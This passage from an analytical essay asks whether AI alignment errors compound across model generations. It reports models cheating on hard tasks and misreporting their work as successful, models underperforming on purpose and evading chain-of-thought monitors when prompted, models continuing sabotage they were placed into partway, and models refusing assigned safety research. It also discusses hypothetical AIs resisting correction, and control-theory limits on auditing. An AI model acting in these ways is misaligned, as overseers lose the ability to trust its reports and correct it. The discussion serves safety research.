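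Greenblatt also had separate copies of the model review the work. This helped, but after reading the write-ups, the reviewers sometimes wrongly concluded that the work had succeeded, occasionally even when they had been told exactly what kind of cheating to look for. On some very hard tasks without a clean automatic score, the models cheated well over half the time. Runs that cheated achieved less but looked better, so a company that kept the best-looking runs as training examples would be selecting for cheating.

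His explanation is that reinforcement learning on hard-to-check tasks rewards work that looks successful. He thinks models are improving faster at making their work seem good than at doing good work. This is the closest public description of the pattern in the ten-direction example. But the gap he describes between appearance and quality can widen even while quality improves.

The evidence is the impressions of one experienced user, Greenblatt, who notes that he gives the models unusually hard work and that some of their failures may reflect a lack of skill. He saw much more cheating from Opus 4.6 than from Opus 4.5, but he had also begun to set harder tasks at about the time Opus 4.6 came out. Opus 4.6 less often left work badly incomplete, which he attributes mostly to its ability to handle five times as much text at once. Although he used both models heavily, he therefore can't say whether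 the underlying fault grew between them.

He gives about a 70% chance that the faults he describes will be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45% chance that they will almost disappear, on tasks that are as hard for the models of that time as current tasks are for current models. He expects similar faults to persist on questions where experts disagree and checking an answer is nearly as hard as producing one. If he is right, companies will soon correct the faults that customers can see, and the rest will be harder to notice.

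In one reply, Wei Dai accepted the problem but saw greater danger in a model that tries to solve alignment problems and makes innocent mistakes than in one that doesn't try hard. People can notice a lack of effort even on easy tasks, so developers may well fix it. An honest model that is not good enough would produce flawed solutions that look right to people and to itself. Strictly speaking, such mistakes are not alignment error, since the model is trying to do what its developers intend, but they could still harm its successors.

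*Alignment will happen by default*, a more optimistic post from November 2025, counts it as a good sign that models admit to cheating when asked. Its author also expects that companies now use models to monitor their own cheating, and that people see less of it as a result. That could be true of cheating that a monitor recognises, but Greenblatt is mostly concerned with work that often fools the monitor too.

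### Fewer flags and a less readable model

AI companies are measuring less misbehavior in their newer models. OpenAI has monitors that read chains of thought, the reasoning that models write out before they answer. In figures EleutherAI collected, the rate of deception these monitors detected in ordinary use fell from about 4.8% for OpenAI's o3 to 1.6% for GPT-5.2 Thinking.

In April 2026, Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model so far, but said it probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it had released, according to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*. Anthropic compared the model to a skilled mountain guide, who makes fewer mistakes than a novice but takes clients to more dangerous places. An error can do more harm in a more capable system, so risk can rise while error falls.

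In its risk assessment, Anthropic also addressed unobserved directions, concluding that Mythos Preview "does not possess any unknown propensities that would increase alignment risk" (quoted by Redwood Research). Anthropic argued that the assessment would probably have detected a coherently misaligned model. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, accepted Anthropic's view of this model but not the general reasoning. He thinks a model could pass all the evaluations with fairly simple strategies if it had picked them up in training without anyone noticing.

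Greenblatt suspects that results like Anthropic's partly reflect how companies choose their tests. Developers improve the scores they have, while the hardest tasks that people give to models change with every release. One of the measured faults has also barely changed. On impossible tasks, with clear instructions not to cheat, Mythos Preview cheated about 20% of the time, similar to earlier models. That looks like a multiplier close to 1 in a direction that he guesses Anthropic was trying to correct.

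Tests are also weaker evidence if models can recognise them. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, ran scenarios in which a model could sabotage safety research. It found no sabotage by any model it tested, but Claude Opus 4.5 Preview and Sonnet 4.5 often refused to help with certain safety research because of concerns about its direction. The models could not reliably tell the institute's simulated workplace from real use, but when prompted they could still pick out the alignment tests by their tasks.

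UK AISI later reported testing pre-release versions of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, along with two older models. According to the summary in *AI safety at the frontier*, no model started sabotage unprompted, as in the earlier tests. When testers put the models partway through work in which sabotage had already begun, Mythos Preview continued it 7% of the time. The summary also reports that every model, when asked, classified all of these prepared transcripts as tests. The models may not consider whether they are being tested unless asked, so the absence of unprompted sabotage is still evidence about behaviour in real use, though weaker evidence.

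OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, shows both trends. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But Astra could control its written reasoning better than Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected and sometimes got past the internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI saw no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text.

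The weaker monitoring probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, but the size of the real improvement is uncertain. If Astra misbehaved as often as Sol but received half the flags, the monitors would have to be catching half as large a share of its misbehaviour. The evidence of evasion comes mostly from tests in which researchers told the model to evade, so it doesn't establish a drop that large on ordinary work. Monitors also see what a model does, not only what it writes in its reasoning.

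Other measurements in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) have similar limits. OpenAI measures how often a model reasons about how people will grade or monitor it, but counts only reasoning that appears in the chain of thought. A model that wrote less there would score better even if nothing else had changed. OpenAI has also dropped two older tests for prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads) because recent models score near the maximum on them. On the replacement tests, resistance rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, which cuts the failure rate by a factor of about 18. OpenAI warns that readers generally shouldn't compare scores across system cards. Six days after the release, it added a note that seeing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

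There is a dispute about why Astra is harder to monitor. Fortune (2026) reports that it uses a new technique, recurrent depth, in which part of the reasoning is not in natural language. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues said that the first press report had caused undue alarm. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the system card, reports that OpenAI attributes little or none of the lost monitorability to the technique, though the commentator has doubts. If the technique is responsible, the loss came from a design choice and had little to do with inheritance from earlier models.

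The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, did worse on something OpenAI was testing. Reuters reported in September 2026, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release. In internal tests it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, an area where OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra improved on Sol. OpenAI detected this problem and acted on it, but because companies withhold some models, the record of released models will look smoother than the full sequence of systems they train.

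### Growth or late discovery?

More faults could appear over time even if alignment error isn't growing. Tests may have improved, as the re-scored models suggest, or models may have become more capable. A model that can't plan a sabotage will never carry one out, whatever its dispositions, so the first successful attempt may reflect a new ability more than a new inclination. Astra's success at evading monitors when researchers asked it to is mostly evidence of ability. It shows that misbehaviour would be harder to catch, but not that Astra is more inclined to misbehave.

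Longer tasks also give a model more chances to go wrong. A model with a 1% chance of cheating in each hour of work will cheat in 1% of one-hour tasks but in about 15% of sixteen-hour tasks, although its disposition is the same. Greenblatt noticed that cheating rose with the amount of AI work in a task, but he suspects that the difficulty of large tasks explains only part of this.

Wider use exposes rare faults. If a fault appears in one conversation in a million, a test of 10,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of finding it. If 500 million people each have one conversation a week, the fault will appear about 500 times a week. An increase in reported incidents is therefore weak evidence of growing error unless someone also knows how much use has increased.

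The record supports the view that faults were discovered late much better than the view that they grew. Some of the best evidence comes from the re-scored model cards. If an unobserved fault had been growing with every generation, the newest models should score worst for it once a newer audit began to measure it. In Anthropic's cards, however, newer models have better overall scores. EleutherAI also estimated the trend in total misbehaviour from two sources that it expects to err in opposite directions, and got a range from roughly flat to slowly falling.

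An overall score can improve while one fault within it grows, and Anthropic may have trained its newer models against some of what the newer audits measure. Slanted advice on research questions that people can't check matters most for compounding, but nobody has tested a series of Claude or GPT models for it, so the existing results don't show whether it has grown or shrunk since 2024.

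## Would a well-aligned AI correct the errors its overseers cannot see?

So far, the linear model has treated each AI system as only passing on its faults. But a system that helps build its successor could also find and remove faults, including some that no test measures. Overseers would then not have to measure every direction, because the AI would correct errors in the rest.

### How rough alignment could improve by itself

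The best-known version of this argument is Paul Christiano's. In *Corrigibility* (2017), he calls an AI system corrigible if it helps people find and correct its mistakes, keeps them informed about what it is doing and leaves them in effective control. He argues that most agents with goals would prefer to build successors that share their own preferences. If such an agent has a slightly distorted copy of its overseer's preferences, its successors will inherit the distortion and may add to it. A corrigible agent would instead prefer successors that share the overseer's preferences. It may know these only approximately, but it knows the overseer would like the approximation to improve.

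Developers would then only need to get close enough for the AI to be corrigible, and each generation would bring the next one closer. Christiano calls this a broad basin of attraction, meaning a wide set of starting points from which a system moves toward the same end state. He compares a chain of AI systems to a walk along the bottom of a ravine, where someone who strays a little way up the side comes back down, while many people picture a walk along a balance beam, where any slip means a fall.

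If an agent accepts correction only because it shares its overseer's long-term values and finds obedience useful for promoting them, a slight difference in values would make the two adversaries, and the agent would stop cooperating. Christiano therefore proposes an agent that acts on what the overseer wants in the short term, including the ability to switch the agent off. He thinks this is fairly easy to learn. An agent doesn't need a detailed model of people to predict that someone who presses an off button wants the machine to stop, and a more capable agent should predict such things better.

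In the linear model, an AI could stop the unobserved error from growing by correcting a modest share of it. In the ten-direction example, that error grows by a factor of 1.2 each generation. If the AI finds and removes a fraction c of it while building its successor, the multiplier becomes 1.2 × (1 − c), which is below 1 whenever c is more than a sixth. Removing a quarter of the error brings the multiplier down to 0.9. The AI has to catch enough of the error in every direction where it would otherwise grow, including any that affect how well the AI investigates.

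Christiano describes the argument as informal and somewhat simplified. He accepts that some small changes to a system would take it out of the ravine, so developers have to make sure that such changes are unlikely. He also accepts that an agent that has learned corrigibility could still fail in unfamiliar situations, and that corrigibility doesn't adequately protect against such failures.

### Does it matter how many ways there are to drift?

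In an online discussion in 2020, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objected that an AI system can change in a vast number of ways as it learns, and that corrigibility is stable only if the system corrects drift in every one of them. It is hard to believe that the system would succeed in all of them.

Byrnes would accept the claim if developers could measure corrigibility perfectly and penalize every shortfall in training, because training reliably reduces whatever it penalizes, however many parts the system has. But nobody can measure it perfectly, because corrigibility depends partly on motives, and an agent that only pretends to be corrigible can take exactly the same actions as one that is. The system therefore has to monitor itself, and drift could escape the monitoring, weaken it, weaken the desire to stay corrigible, or distort the system's idea of what corrigibility means.

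Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, replied that one could attack "1 + 1 = 2" in the same way, since it requires that 1 + 1 is not 3, not 4, and so on. The number of conditions doesn't matter there because a single argument covers them all. Most ways of handling a glass would break it, he added, but that doesn't mean every glass in his house is broken. He thought a single argument covered drift too, because an intelligent agent that wants to stay corrigible and understands what it is doing won't choose a change that makes it less corrigible.

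The commenter Vaniver thought the analogy with addition failed. The cases "not 3" and "not 4" are alike, so one proof covers both. But the claim that he is the only person who uses the name Vaniver becomes less plausible with every additional person, because each has to be checked separately. If the directions in which an AI can drift are dissimilar, an attractor becomes less plausible as their number grows. Shah partly accepted this but didn't think it made the attractor implausible.

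The chance that an AI corrects drift in every direction depends heavily on whether its successes and failures share a cause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it has a 99% chance of correcting drift in each direction. If those chances are independent, it has a 37% chance of correcting all of 100 directions and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of correcting all of 1,000. If instead it succeeds or fails everywhere for the same reason, and that reason has a 90% chance of holding, it has a 90% chance of correcting them all, whether there are a hundred or a million. The fine-tuning experiments suggest that real cases fall between these extremes, since correcting one fault often reduced others, but not in every setting.

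Shah's caveats in the exchange seem more important for a chain of AI systems than the count of dimensions. He said he had small random changes in mind, and that a network would certainly not stay corrigible if developers trained it on an objective that gave it no incentive to be. Companies train every generation hard on coding and other measured work. An AI that wants to remain corrigible can decline to make a bad change itself, but it can't decline the changes that training makes to it. It would have to notice the damage and persuade people to alter the training.

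Byrnes also doubted that an agent could foresee how learning would change its goals. He imagined an AI, devoted to its supervisor, that reads a psychology textbook and realises how deeply she cares about her best friend. Because it tends to adopt her attitudes, it comes to care about the friend too. It then resolves to always help the supervisor unless she tries to hurt the friend. The exception will probably never matter, but the AI is no longer corrigible and, given its new goals, doesn't want to go back. Byrnes admitted that his argument rested on a made-up story, and said that the case for the basin seemed to as well.

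Shah answered that any goal could drift like this, even making money, so the story was no special reason to doubt corrigibility. He expected agents to get better at keeping their goals stable as they became more intelligent. Byrnes agreed that the problem was general, but he had understood corrigibility as a proposed solution to it. He asked whether AI systems would learn to keep their goals stable before they became capable enough for goal drift to be dangerous. Neither had evidence about which would happen first.

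### Near misses that resist repair

Vaniver pointed out that people were defending two claims under one name. One is that a corrigible AI will notice and correct its own drift, which makes corrigibility a stable attractor. The other is that a partly corrigible AI will help developers make it fully corrigible, which makes the basin around corrigibility broad. In the linear model, stability means that small errors shrink. Breadth means that much larger errors also shrink, including those too large for the linear model to be reliable. Breadth implies that there are no dead ends close to real corrigibility, and Vaniver doubted it more than stability.

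Byrnes gave an example of such a dead end. Shah had suggested that an agent with a 95% correct definition of corrigibility would help people reach 100%. Byrnes imagined an AI that always does what its supervisor wants, except that it refuses to cause the extinction of Amazonian frogs. The exception would rarely matter, so the AI would look more than 99.9% corrigible. But it would work against any attempt to remove the exception.

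An AI that mistakenly believes its supervisor wants the frogs protected at any cost behaves the same as one that wants this itself, until the supervisor says otherwise. The first then gives way, while the second resists correction. Their alignment errors are the same size by any measure based on ordinary behaviour. Christiano's argument works well for errors in what the AI believes its overseers want, but not for errors in whether it cares what they want.

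In a separate discussion of a similar problem, a writer argued that any AI close enough to alignment would correct itself. A commenter replied that other basins might lie nearby, with dangerous saddle regions in between, and described a model that is partly aligned, partly selfish and wise enough to hide its selfishness. The writer answered that an agent changes itself only toward some ideal, and that a mostly aligned agent's ideal would be whatever its creators wanted, which would include no selfishness. The commenter thought an agent with some wish to survive would more likely entrench that wish, since developers who knew about it might replace the agent. The writer then accepted that beyond some degree of selfishness an agent would become more selfish, and placed that threshold on the border of the basin. This picture is milder than the ten-direction example, in which the saddle is at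 zero error and even the smallest unobserved error grows.

The border of the basin may be much closer in some directions than in others. A commenter on Wei Dai's *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022) guessed that, with appropriate care, the basin is very thin along some dimensions and very thick along others. For example, suppose that three unobserved errors would each grow by a factor of 1.2 without the AI's help. Suppose also that the AI gets worse at removing an error as the error grows, because larger errors distort its judgement more.

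| Invented direction | Share of the error the AI removes when the error is tiny | Loss in that share per unit of error | Error shrinks if it starts below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless reporting | 40% | 5 points | 4.67 |
| Slanted research judgement | 20% | 20 points | 0.17 |
| Reluctance to accept correction | 10% | 20 points | No level |

The basin for careless reporting is thick, but the one for slanted judgement is so thin that one bad batch of training examples could push the system out of it. Reluctance to accept correction has no basin, because the AI never removes as much as the required sixth of the error. Averaging the three kinds of error would hide this, since the AI removes 23% of a tiny error on average, which is more than a sixth.

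Dai's post is mainly about a different weakness, which is that overseers may be wrong about their own values. For example, they may give too much weight to a current ideology or prefer advisers who agree with them. A corrigible AI would faithfully serve these distorted preferences. That isn't alignment error as defined here, but it means corrigibility leads to a good outcome only if people and AI together also converge on better values. Dai adds that the same convergence would benefit approaches that give an AI human values directly, which weakens the case for preferring corrigibility.

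The commenter hoped that an AI could work out values roughly as people do, using its current standards of reasoning to find mistakes in its reasoning. Dai doubted that humanity would take enough care over this, because by his generous estimate only the equivalent of three people worked full time on the relevant questions. He thought that without more effort, people would have to rely on the basin happening to be thick in every dimension.

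Another reply to Dai gives a reason to think errors need not accumulate from one AI to the next: each corrigible successor refers back to the same overseers, not to its predecessor's copy of their preferences. The overseers would then act like the fixed share of real data that kept the models in Vu and colleagues' theory from drifting. But this requires the overseers' judgement to stay independent of the AI. If researchers learn which methods are promising mostly from a slanted AI adviser, the overseers will drift along with the successive AIs, and the AI can serve their wishes perfectly while the slant grows.

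### Testing a ship on a lake

In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025), Jeremy Gillen argues that if an AI sincerely helps its developers find its flaws, the process will quickly fix the detectable problems but run out of fuel before it reaches the main ones. When a reader asked what the fuel was, he agreed that he meant something like the ability to learn from safe tests about unsafe conditions.

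Gillen compares the task to building a new kind of cargo ship that has to survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, when the builders can test it only on a lake. They will soon fix leaks and drag, which show up on the lake. The difficult part is predicting how the ocean differs, with its larger waves, salt, rust and human mistakes, and strengthening the ship accordingly, because fixing only the problems found on the lake will not make it seaworthy.

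The real test of an AI would come after it has helped run perhaps ten large research projects, designed improvements to itself and thought hard about why it does what it does. Gillen suggests several ways this could reveal goals that earlier testing missed. A system might behave well out of habit and drop the habit after examining it. It might defer to an imagined overseer only while it thinks the overseer knows more than it does. Developers can train away any bad behaviour they notice, but they usually can't tell whether they have removed the cause or taught the system to pass the test.

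Gillen thinks the AI's help doesn't solve this, because the AI is also guessing about conditions it hasn't met. It can report flaws it notices in itself, but most of the important ones produce no thoughts it could notice until circumstances change. To do better, it would have to invent a kind of AI whose beliefs and goals engineers could inspect, which is a much bigger job than suggesting adjustments. He concludes that the iterative path is nearly certain to fail. He based this estimate on imagining many designs that would pass every test and fail later, and he concedes that this method could bias it in either direction.

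In a reply on the same page, one reader asked why there couldn't be a middle ground, in which the AI meets a problem, still wants to be corrigible, and tells its developers. Gillen accepted that this could happen but thought most such changes would be sudden, since someone who notices that a habit is pointless usually stops endorsing it at once. The reader replied that religious people often lose their faith in stages, with long periods of suspicion. Gillen agreed that this was a decent analogy, with the developers as the pastor who tries to catch the doubts in time. The possibility of gradual doubt seems to deserve more weight than he gives it, because an AI that reports a growing doubt even once gives its developers evidence that no test supplied.

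Another reader argued that the process needn't stall, because more capable AIs can do more of the work. Gillen answered that his concern was people's ability to correct course, not the quantity of work. The same reader also described how an engineer would test for rusted bolts, by soaking copies of the joints in warm seawater until they have corroded as much as they would in ten years, then putting them under stress. That is a good model for AI testing, but it works because engineers already know that bolts rust and that heat speeds up rusting. Nobody has a comparable list of what degrades in an AI system, though an AI could help write one.

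*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that today's systems generalize fairly safely to situations outside their training, and that if they do so on the basis of strange, inhuman drives, more powerful systems plausibly could too. This safe generalization is evidence against the claim that unfamiliar conditions usually bring out hidden goals. It is weaker evidence about systems that redesign themselves, because no existing system has done that.

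### Handing over work that nobody can check

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* considers the conditions under which people could hand over nearly all the work to AIs, including building and aligning successors, managing risks and making strategic decisions. It defines a "Basin of Good Deference", which contains AIs that are aligned, wise and competent enough to ensure that the AIs they build are more so. Being in the basin requires more than corrigibility, because an AI that sincerely wants correction but has poor judgement could still make a catastrophic choice, such as advancing capabilities too quickly.

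Much of the post is about work that people can't check, such as conceptual research and high-level strategy. Improving the next generation's alignment is also work of this kind. The condition is hard to meet because current models often make such work look better than it is. Redwood Research suggests aiming for AIs that match the best human experts at safety research and judgement, and that stay aligned through the equivalent of decades of work. The author guesses that most of the difficulty is in meeting that standard for a month or so, and that AIs could then extend the period themselves.

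AIs don't need to meet the standard in every respect from the start. If they are good at everything except strategy, people could make the strategic choices until later AIs can. Human overseers would then cover the directions in which the AI's own basin is thin or missing. This would work only while people can keep up, and only if they know which directions those are.

The post also proposes a way to influence the order in which AIs gain abilities, which worried Byrnes. Developers could try to bring forward the skills that safety research needs, such as careful reasoning about messy questions, and hand over to AIs only slightly more capable than necessary. Weaker systems are easier to oversee and probably less likely to scheme (deceive their developers in pursuit of their own aims). The post leaves open whether this will be possible, because the skills needed for a safe handover might come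 with dangerous ones.

The post tentatively puts the chance that the AIs manage the risks successfully at more than 90%, given a good start and about a month's lead over competitors. The overall chance could still be poor, because this estimate assumes most of what Byrnes and Gillen dispute. The post leaves scheming to be solved separately. The author is fairly confident that something like the basin exists, but says it is unclear how it works.

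The plan also assumes that ordinary changes in circumstances, without scheming or tampering, are unlikely to make good behavioural tests highly misleading. Gillen thinks such changes are what will make the tests misleading.

### Which premises matter most

The number of directions matters less than whether the AI's remaining errors affect its willingness and ability to correct errors. An AI that wants correction and reasons well could remove a large share of the faults that no person has listed, and removing a modest share is enough to turn slow growth in error into decline. It would remove faults in its own judgement much less reliably. For example, the system with the slanted research advice may want to be fair and may review its advice every week for bias. But corrigibility doesn't make it better at detecting the bias, because it will weigh the evidence for its favoured methods with the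 same slant.

Evidence about whether AIs would be willing to correct these errors is mixed. The two Claude models that refused some of UK AISI's safety research did so openly, which is far better than hidden sabotage because people can respond to an open refusal. But each time, the model still put its own judgement ahead of its overseers' on work that the basin argument depends on it doing.

There is less evidence about ability. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, Sonnet 5 made useful repairs to a system like its successor. But the researchers had named the faults in advance, so the experiment did not test whether Sonnet 5 could discover unknown ones.

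## How much must oversight cover to keep error bounded?

If people cannot rely on AI systems to find faults in the systems' own judgement, they have to look for those faults themselves, and they can check only so much. Control theory, the branch of engineering that uses measurements and corrections to hold machines such as aircraft near a target, has exact results on how much checking is enough. Most of the proofs assume linear systems, so the results apply to AI only as far as the linear model does.

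### What the tests have to reveal

Suppose a company runs all its tests every generation. In the linear model, each result is a weighted sum of the errors in the different directions. The results form the vector y(t) = C e(t), where C is a matrix with one row per test and one column per direction. The system is observable if someone who knew C and the matrix M could work out the whole error e from the results of enough successive generations.

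A direction that no test measures can still be observable in this sense. In the coupled example that grows by 10% a generation, each unit of slant adds 0.3 to the next generation's false test claims, which otherwise halve. If the company measures false claims at 1 and then at 1.1, halving accounts for 0.5 of the second measurement. The slant added the other 0.6, so it must have been 2. The company can calculate this only if it knows the coupling, and the estimate is very sensitive to measurement error when the coupling is weak. An error of 0.1 in the second measurement shifts the estimated slant by 0.33 when the coupling is 0.3, but would shift it by 10 if the coupling were 0.01.

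*Intermittent Kalman Filtering* (Park and Sahai, 2013) gives the standard check for whether a system is observable. For a number λ, the check stacks the matrix λI − M on top of C, where I is the identity matrix. The system is observable if the stacked matrix has full rank for every λ. If it doesn't for some λ, each generation multiplies some mixture of errors by λ, and every test measures that mixture as zero. That λ is called an unobservable eigenvalue.

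Detectability is a weaker condition, which holds if every unobservable eigenvalue is below 1 in size, so that any error the tests cannot reveal shrinks by itself. The ten-direction example is not detectable, because no test responds to the direction that grows. If that direction had a multiplier of 0.9, the system would be detectable but still not observable, because the tenth error would shrink without overseers ever learning its size.

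Oversight therefore needs to reveal only the errors that would otherwise grow. This requires much less testing than checking for every error, but someone has to know that error shrinks in the untested directions, which is hard to know about a direction nobody has thought of.

Combining several faults into one score can also hide their growth. Suppose a test reports the sum of two errors that each grow by a factor of 1.2 per generation, and a model starts with errors of 1 and −1, perhaps too much confidence in one method and too little in another. The score stays at zero while both errors grow. If the factors were 1.2 and 1.1, the score would be 0, 0.1, 0.23 and 0.40 over the first four generations, so the errors would become visible, though slowly.

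Overseers must also be able to correct the errors they see. Control engineers have a matching condition, stabilizability, which requires that corrections can reach every direction in which error grows. Before 2003, for example, dairy farmers could see fertility declining, but the selection index did not directly correct for it.

### Audits that reach a direction only sometimes

Suppose a company knows of 40 directions in which error would grow by a factor of 1.2 per generation if left alone. It can test for all of them, but it has the staff to audit and correct only some in each generation, and it picks these at random. Let p be the share it picks (not the coupling, as earlier), c the multiplier when an audit leads to correction, and g the multiplier otherwise. This example ignores fresh error for now.

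Over a long run of T generations, an audit reaches a given direction about pT times. The error is then its starting value times c to the power pT and g to the power (1 − p)T. Taking logarithms, the average change in the logarithm of the error per generation is

p ln c + (1 − p) ln g

The typical error shrinks if this is below zero. With c = 0.5 and g = 1.2, that happens when p is above 21%, so the company has to audit at least 9 of the 40 directions per generation.

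The mean squared error follows a different rule. Squaring the error squares its multiplier, and the audits are independent of the current error, so each generation multiplies the mean square by

p c² + (1 − p) g²

This is below 1 when p is above 37%, which means 15 audits. The same reasoning works for any power of the error.

| What has to stay bounded | Condition | Smallest share p | Audits per generation, out of 40 |
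|---|---|---|---|
| Typical error | p ln c + (1 − p) ln g < 0 | 21% | 9 |
| Mean error | p c + (1 − p) g < 1 | 29% | 12 |
| Mean squared error | p c² + (1 − p) g² < 1 | 37% | 15 |
| Mean fourth power of error | p c⁴ + (1 − p) g⁴ < 1 | 53% | 22 |

With 9 audits, the typical error shrinks by about 1.5% a generation. Over fifty generations it roughly halves, while the mean error grows eightfold. The error stays small in most directions, but in a few that go a long time without an audit it grows enough to dominate the mean.

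The cause is the long gaps between audits. With 9 audits a generation, each further missed generation makes a gap 22.5% less likely but multiplies the squared error by 1.44. Since 0.775 × 1.44 is 1.12, long gaps add more to the mean square than short ones, although they are rarer. At any time, an average of 1.5 of the 40 directions have gone at least 13 generations without an audit, and their error has grown more than tenfold since their last audit. With 15 audits a generation, the average is 0.09 directions.

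Which threshold matters depends on how harm rises with error. If harm is proportional to error, the threshold for the mean matters. If serious harm comes mainly from rare, very large errors, as a loss of control probably would, the typical error is a bad guide to the harm, and even the threshold for the mean square may be too lenient. Real errors level off somewhere, so no average is actually infinite, but the thresholds still mark where rare extremes start to account for most of the total.

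A company that only just meets a threshold can still have large error. Suppose each generation adds fresh error of typical size s, as in the earlier model. The root mean square error then settles at about 12.6s with 15 audits, 2.5s with 20, and 1.15s with all 40. *LQG Control with Minimum Directed Information* (2015) draws the same distinction between bounded and small error for machines that a controller steers with limited information. The size of the disturbances affects the minimum information needed to keep error below a chosen level, but not the minimum needed to keep it bounded.

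### What engineers learned from lost measurements

Random audits resemble the problem of tracking a moving vehicle with a sensor network that loses some readings over unreliable wireless links, which Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues (2004) studied in *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*. A Kalman filter estimates a quantity that cannot be measured directly by predicting how it will change and adjusting the prediction to each new reading. When a reading is lost, the filter has only the prediction, and the estimate becomes less certain.

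The mean squared error of the estimate provably stays bounded when readings arrive above a critical rate. At or below that rate, the error grows without limit from some starting points. The critical rate is at least 1 − 1/α², where α is the size of the largest eigenvalue. This lower bound is 36% for α = 1.25 and about 31% for α = 1.2. In a simulation with α = 1.25, raising the arrival rate slightly, from below the critical value to above it, cut the error about a thousandfold.

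The 31% is lower than the 37% for audits because a Kalman filter gives more weight to a new reading when it is more uncertain. One accurate reading can remove almost all the uncertainty that built up during a gap, which corresponds to c = 0. Sinopoli and colleagues' formula for a simpler filter, which always adjusts by the same proportion, gives the same 37% as audits if each reading halves the error. A company could approach 31% if its audits found the full size of an error and training then removed all of it.

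When error has several directions, the formula 1 − 1/α² is exact in some cases and too optimistic in others. Sinopoli and colleagues proved it exact when the tests measure every direction independently, or when only one direction grows. *Towards Finding the Critical Value for Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (Mo and Sinopoli, 2010) shows that it remains exact under a much weaker condition if the system's directions can be separated. Directions with multipliers of different sizes can share one mixed test, and only those with multipliers of equal size need independent tests.

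Their example of a system that fails this condition has multipliers of 2 and −2 and a single test that measures the sum of the two errors. A negative multiplier reverses the sign of the error each generation. For example, developers might overcorrect an overconfident model, making the next one too timid by an even larger margin. The critical rate for this system is 94% instead of 75%. With multipliers of 1.2 and −1.2, it would be 52% instead of 31%.

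Censi (2009), in *Geometric remarks on Kalman filtering with intermittent observations*, objected to the usual reading of these results, that a system behaves completely differently on either side of the critical rate. For a single direction, the mean absolute error stays bounded if the arrival rate is above 1 − 1/g, which is 17% for a multiplier of 1.2. The estimate's uncertainty also settles into a stable pattern at any arrival rate above zero, though the pattern may include very large values. He concluded that the choice of average needs its own justification. For AI oversight, that justification would have to be a view about how much worse a large error is than several small ones.

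### How much information the corrections need

The data-rate theorem asks how many bits per generation a controller needs, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Suppose an error lies somewhere in a range of width 1 and then doubles. The range now has width 2, and one well-chosen question halves it again, so a multiplier of 2 takes one bit per generation. In general, the information rate has to exceed the sum of the base-2 logarithms of the multipliers above 1:

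R > Σ log₂ gᵢ, over all directions with gᵢ > 1

With coupling, the theorem uses the sizes of the eigenvalues instead of the multipliers. *Stabilizability of stochastic linear systems with finite feedback data rates* (Nair and Evans, 2005) extends it to systems that random disturbances keep pushing off course.

The required rates are small. A direction with a multiplier of 1.2 needs 0.26 bits per generation, or about one yes-or-no answer every four generations. Forty such directions need 10.5 bits per generation. Directions where error shrinks need none, so the ten-direction example needs 0.26 bits per generation.

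The audit rule for typical error is another form of the same condition. An audit multiplies error by 0.5 instead of 1.2, a reduction by a factor of 2.4, or 1.26 bits. Auditing 21% of generations therefore provides an average of 0.26 bits per generation.

Even very crude answers can be enough to keep error bounded. *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (Kostina, Peres and colleagues, 2018) proves that one yes-or-no answer per step can control any single multiplier from 1 up to, but not including, 2. The paper's controller assumes that the error lies within some range centered on zero, asks only which side of zero it is on, and pushes it the other way by a set amount. Suppose the multiplier is 1.2 and fresh error never exceeds B. Each step then multiplies the range's half-width by 0.6 and adds B, so the half-width settles at 2.5B.

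An unusually large disturbance could push the error outside the assumed range, making the corrections too small, so the controller occasionally uses a question to check whether the error is still in range. If it isn't, the controller quickly widens the range until it contains the error, then resumes narrowing it. The method still works if a small share of the answers is lost. AI overseers could copy the idea by occasionally testing whether a fault is far larger than they believe, in addition to tracking its usual direction. However, the proof assumes that each correction moves the error by a known amount, which is rarely true in training.

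If so few bits are enough, lack of data can't be the main obstacle. But those bits have to be about the errors that are growing, and the billion decisions made by Anthropic's action monitor may contain nothing about slanted research advice.

The data-rate theorem assumes a perfect measurement and a limited channel to the controller. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Sensing Information Is Needed to Control an Unstable Linear System?*, instead assumed that the measurement itself loses information. They proved that the measurement results must carry information about the growing part of the system at least as fast as the theorem requires, and that no later analysis of the results can make up a shortfall.

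Meeting that minimum may still not keep the error bounded. Overseers could be almost certain that an error is tiny while leaving a small chance that it is enormous. They would lack very little information by the usual measure, yet the mean squared error could be huge. Li and colleagues add a term to the required rate for cases like this, where the remaining uncertainty does not follow a normal distribution. The term is zero for some kinds of measurement, including linear ones with normally distributed noise.

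### Faults that share a cause

The company needs 15 audits per generation if correcting one fault does nothing for the other 39. But the fine-tuning experiments suggest that many faults share causes, such as the "toxic persona" feature. Suppose the 40 directions form eight families of five, and correcting any one direction halves the error in its whole family. The company then has to reach only 37% of the families, which takes three audits per generation.

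The company also needs far fewer audits if correcting one fault partly corrects the others in its family. If an audit halves the error it targets and cuts the error in the other four members by 10%, the company needs five audits, each in a different family. These figures assume that the correction weakens the shared cause. If the other faults improve only in proportion to the error the audit removes, they stop improving once the audited fault is nearly gone.

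Harmful coupling instead increases the number of audits needed. If each audit raises the multiplier of every unaudited direction by 1%, the number needed for a bounded mean square rises from 15 to 27, because the audits cause part of the growth they have to offset.

### Regular and random schedules

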